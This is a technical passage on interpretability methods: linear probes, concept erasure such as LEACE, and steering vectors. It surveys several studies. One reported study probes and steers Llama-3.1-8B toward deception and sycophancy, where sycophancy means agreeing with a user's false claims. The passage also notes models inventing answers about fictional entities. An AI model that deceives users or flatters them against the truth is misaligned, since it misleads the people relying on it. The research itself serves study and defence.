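In the spatial study, the model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the place could be the last token before the full stop at layer 24, the feature is the six-way relation label, and the dataset consists of template sentences. The probes' accuracy of 1.00 supports a claim about formation for that combination, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on the part of the activation that the probes use.

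The definition of use refers to a particular intervention, so a representation can count as used under one intervention but not another. The two main kinds of intervention are steering and erasure, which removes information from the activations.

### Erasing what a linear probe can find

Removing the component of every activation along the probe's weight vector may not erase the class label, because the label may still be readable from what remains. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1 and a mean difference of (10, 1), the best weight vector is (0.1, 1), which gives 76% accuracy. After the component along it is removed, a new probe can still reach 69% accuracy using the perpendicular direction. If the mean difference is (100, 10) instead, the new probe still classifies more than 99.9999% of examples correctly.

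Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, deals with this by training a probe, removing the component along the probe's weight vector, and repeating both steps on what remains until no linear probe does better than a constant guess. This can remove far more information than necessary. In the example, the second round removes the only remaining direction, so every activation ends up at the same point and all other information is lost too.

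EleutherAI showed that for a label with two values, neutralizing the mean difference δ is both necessary and sufficient to keep every linear predictor from beating a constant guess. Sufficiency follows from the earlier theorem, and necessity follows from its converse, since on a smooth loss some linear predictor can beat a constant guess if δ isn't zero.

Projecting out δ is enough to make the class means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a 2023 method from EleutherAI, does the same while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a two-valued label, its formula is

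x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ,

where μ is the overall mean and w is the least-squares probe's weight vector. The method uses both directions: w determines how much to subtract from each activation, and δ determines the direction in which to subtract it. Afterwards, every activation has the same score on the original probe, and the two class means coincide. In the example with the mean difference (10, 1), LEACE moves activations by an average squared distance of about 76, compared with 124 for projecting out δ.

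If erasing the linear information about a label leaves the output unchanged, the model probably didn't need that information at that layer. But the model could still have used non-linear information, as the small network did when it answered whether a text mentioned a country. LEACE would have had almost nothing to erase there, because the two classes had almost the same mean. A model can also recover the erased information from tokens the researcher didn't edit.

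If the output does change, the cause could be something other than the label, because erasing the mean difference also removes every other average difference between the classes, such as a difference in sentence length.

### Which vector to add when the model's own is unknown

Steering tests whether a change in one direction is enough to change the output. If the model's later computation depended on a known score β·x + α, a step along β would raise that score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. In practice, researchers don't know β, and the model may rely on a concept that only correlates with their labels, for example because some statements labeled "true" are common misconceptions.

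EleutherAI proved that, in this situation, a step along the mean difference, δ, has the largest worst-case effect on the model's own score. The theorem assumes only that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. Under that assumption, the score's direction, β, has a positive dot product with δ, so adding δ always raises the score. For any direction that isn't a positive multiple of δ, some β satisfies the assumption but has a negative dot product with that direction, so a step in that direction would lower the score.

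The probe's weight vector doesn't have this guarantee. In the example with mean difference δ = (10, 1), suppose the model's score uses β = (1, −0.5), which classifies 68% of examples correctly with the best threshold. Adding δ raises the score by 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Adding the best probe's weight vector, (0.1, 1), changes the score by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so steering with the more accurate probe moves the score in the wrong direction.

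The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, since β·δ can be positive but arbitrarily small. It also assumes that the model computes the concept as a linear function of the activation. If later layers use the activation non-linearly, the same vector can have opposite effects on two inputs. The worst case may also be irrelevant for a particular model, where another vector could work better than the mean difference.

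### Mean differences against logistic directions

Marks and Tegmark made an influential early comparison in 2023, using LLaMA-2 models. They first looked for activations that the model's true-or-false answers depended on. They gave a model a prompt that ended by asking whether it is true that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer shifted toward "true".

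In LLaMA-2-13B, replacing activations had a large effect for three groups. The first was at the city's name. The second was at the end of the prompt in later layers, and directly encoded the answer. The third, on which Marks and Tegmark trained their probes, was at the end of the statement and its punctuation mark, where they suspected that the model stored whether the statement was true. Replacing a whole activation shows that something in it matters, but doesn't show which direction matters.

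*The Geometry of Truth* compares directions from different probes by using each one to steer the models. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements changed the models' answers more than the logistic regression direction did. This fits the paper's argument that logistic regression tilts its weight vector away from the truth direction.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the pattern extends to other behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Some probes used the last token, some averaged over tokens, and one used logistic regression with learned token weights. They steered the model by adding vectors at five neighboring layers.

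They mainly measured the model's own judgment of a transcript, by asking it whether the behavior was present and subtracting the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". They divided the shift caused by steering by the normal gap between transcripts with and without the behavior, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a shift as large as the gap. The table gives results on data unlike the training data, with each vector at twice its standard strength. The detection score is the probability that the probe ranks an example of the behavior above an example without it.

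| Test set | Best detector | Best steering vector | Shift in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers in different situations | Mean difference, 0.992 | Mean difference | +0.05 |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic, 0.706 | Mean difference | +0.35 |
| High-stakes conversations | Logistic, 0.774 | Mean difference | +1.34 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | Mean difference at last token, 0.879 | Logistic with learned token weights | +0.77 |

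The paper concludes that logistic regression detects best and the mean difference steers best for deception and high stakes, while the reverse holds for sycophancy. For deception, the detection result depends on combining two test sets, because the mean difference was the better detector on one of them. For sycophancy, the reversal may come from the choice of tokens. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, but the mean difference used for steering was averaged over the whole reply. The researchers did not steer with the last-token mean difference, which was the best detector.

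The comparison also favors the mean difference in some ways. The researchers used the mean difference to choose the layers for both detection and steering. They also scaled each vector so that adding one unit would move the average activation without the behavior to the average activation with it, though only the mean difference can do this exactly. If they instead scaled the logistic vectors by matching the probe's scores, those vectors moved activations a shorter distance, which could explain part of their weaker effect.

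The model's judgment of a transcript often changed without a similar change in what it wrote. The researchers had another language model rate 24 of the model's replies per setting from 1 to 10 for the behavior. On the high-stakes conversations, steering with the mean difference shifted the model's judgment by more than the normal gap, but the other model's rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

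In one case, steering toward sycophancy with the mean difference at standard strength raised the sycophancy rating of replies to arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42, but made the model less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic (a shift of −0.92). The replies also became less coherent. Whether the model "uses" the direction therefore depends on which output is measured.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

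Average effects can also hide failures on individual prompts. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with the mean differences from his 36 datasets on AI assistants' behavior. He computed each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, he measured the model's score for the answer that showed the behavior minus its score for the other answer, before and after steering.

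Steering had a positive average effect across the datasets, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These results don't fit a model whose output depends on a single linear score, because adding the same vector would raise that score by the same amount on every question.

Steering tended to work better when the two classes separated clearly along the steering vector, which is the mean difference between their training activations, and when the differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. The pair differences' components along the steering vector average to its length, so in the least steerable datasets less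 than a quarter of a typical pair's difference lay along it. The rest pointed in directions that canceled out across pairs.

Braun also steered with the vectors from his seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, but they had similar effects on average, and most worked well on the same datasets. He takes this as a sign that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents the behavior, rather than from badly chosen training prompts. But the vectors didn't always help on the same questions, and for some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. A good average result therefore doesn't show that a particular direction is the one the model uses.

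### Two perfect detectors with opposite effects

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 of 26 onward, linear probes ranked every invented case above every real one, with each question scored by a probe that hadn't been trained on it. The model still made up answers to many questions about invented things.

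They then tried to steer the model toward saying that it didn't know. The mean difference between invented and real cases was also a perfect detector, but adding it made the model invent answers more often. They built a second direction from the model's output vectors for cautious and confident opening words, and it was about as accurate a detector. Adding this second direction reduced the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented things, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. The "failed control" in the title therefore applies to the mean difference but only partly to the second direction.

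The two detectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. Both could serve as accurate probes for the same label, but one made the behavior worse and the other improved it, so accuracy alone could not have shown which to use.

The failure of the mean difference is consistent with EleutherAI's theorem. Galeone and colleagues also constructed a direction that promotes declining to answer, and its cosine with the mean difference was slightly negative (−0.06). If the decision to decline depends on a linear score along that direction, the score predicts whether a name is invented no better than a constant guess, so the theorem's assumption doesn't hold. The model can represent whether a name is real without using that information to decide whether to answer.

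They also rotated the second detector's vector 15 degrees toward the direction that promotes declining, then steered the model with it. On new questions, the share the model declined rose from 40% without steering to 73% for 30 obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% for 30 plausible ones. The model wrongly declined one of 55 real questions. These results don't show how much the rotation contributed, because they don't include steering with the original vector. In a smaller trial that did, the model declined 17 of 20 invented cases with the original vector and 18 with the rotated one.

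Removing the component along the second detector hardly changed the model's next-token prediction for the Norlandia question, and Galeone and colleagues describe the signal as invisible to the model's output. But the mean difference was nearly perpendicular to this detector, so the removal left most of that difference in place. A stronger test would apply LEACE, check whether any linear probe could still separate the two kinds of question, and then look at the output.

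Steering worked much better for a simple choice of format. The model normally put code marks around JSON, a common text format for data. Galeone and colleagues steered with the difference between the output vectors for the two possible opening tokens. Strong enough steering removed the marks on every query, while none of 100 random directions of the same length did.

The change was also abrupt, with the marks in all answers at strengths below 2.5 and in none above 3.5. This locates the model's boundary along one line through activation space. Recording where a probe's score crosses zero along the same line would show whether the probe's boundary is in the same place. Even for this behavior, the mean difference between activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to the vector that worked.

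### Steering with six spatial relations

Tehenan and colleagues used steering to test whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct relies on the spatial structure they found with probes. They took directions from a principal component analysis of the probes' weight vectors, rather than using the vectors themselves, and converted these directions back to the full space. They then asked the model where an object was and added one of the directions to the activation at the final token, just before the model generated its answer. They counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the intended relation word.

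Each relation had 100 trials:

| Relation | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%. The probes had decoded all six relations with an accuracy of 1.00, so perfect decoding did not predict which relations would be steerable. Five successes in 100 is fewer than a model would get by choosing uniformly at random among the six relations.

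Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens. But "to the left of" also has several words and succeeded every time, while the single word "behind" did worst. Another possible explanation is the projection, which made the probe vectors for "in front" and "behind" almost exact opposites, although they were nearly perpendicular in the full space. A steering vector for "behind" taken from the projected space could therefore be little more than the reversed "in front" vector, and lack much of what is specific to "behind".

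The main text reports no control that steers with random directions, which matters because a large enough disturbance can change an answer whatever its direction. Random vectors of the same length would probably not produce "above", "below" and "left" each time that answer was the target, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the perfect scores. The 62 successes for "in front" are harder to interpret without knowing how often the model gave that answer under random or no steering.

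The successes also don't show that the model uses a map of physical space. The researchers added the vector immediately before the answer and counted relation words, so the vector could have just made the word "above" more likely. A better test would be to ask about a consequence of the relation without naming the relation. For example, after steering the model toward "the cup is above the table", one could ask which object is nearer the floor. If the answer changed to "the table", the vector would have affected more than the choice of a relation word.

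### What a successful intervention leaves open

A direction can separate the classes, and adding it to the activations can change the output, even if the model never uses the class information on ordinary inputs. Suppose activations of one class lie at (1, 0), those of the other lie at (−1, 0), and the output depends only on whether the second coordinate is above 0.5. The direction (1, 1) separates the classes perfectly, and adding it to any of these activations raises the second coordinate to 1, which changes the output. But the second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so the difference between the classes never affects the output.

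Some researchers avoid adding an arbitrary amount by replacing only an activation's component along a direction with the component from a real example of the other class. This doesn't solve the problem in the example, because replacing the component along (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which also has a second coordinate that never occurs naturally. Adding or erasing the mean difference, (2, 0), reveals the problem because neither changes the output. Comparing several directions and combining steering with erasure therefore gives better evidence than one successful steering experiment.

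The model may also use a different concept from the one the researcher had in mind. Marks and Tegmark's true statements about cities, such as "The city of Beijing is in China", also tend to name a closely associated city and country. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model assigned it was 0.85. A steering vector that changes the model's answers on these statements could therefore act on truth or on association. Adding "not" to the statements separates the two, and the correlation for the negated statements was −0.63. A vector that still moves answers toward the correct side on the negated statements is more likely to concern truth.

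Steering can also fail when the model does use the representation. The vector might be too weak, point in the wrong direction, or be applied at the wrong layer. In the study of safety-relevant behaviors, detection of high-stakes situations worked best at layer 20, but steering had its largest effect at layers 6 to 10. By layer 20, the model may already have passed the relevant information to other tokens, so changing the original activation would no longer affect that information.
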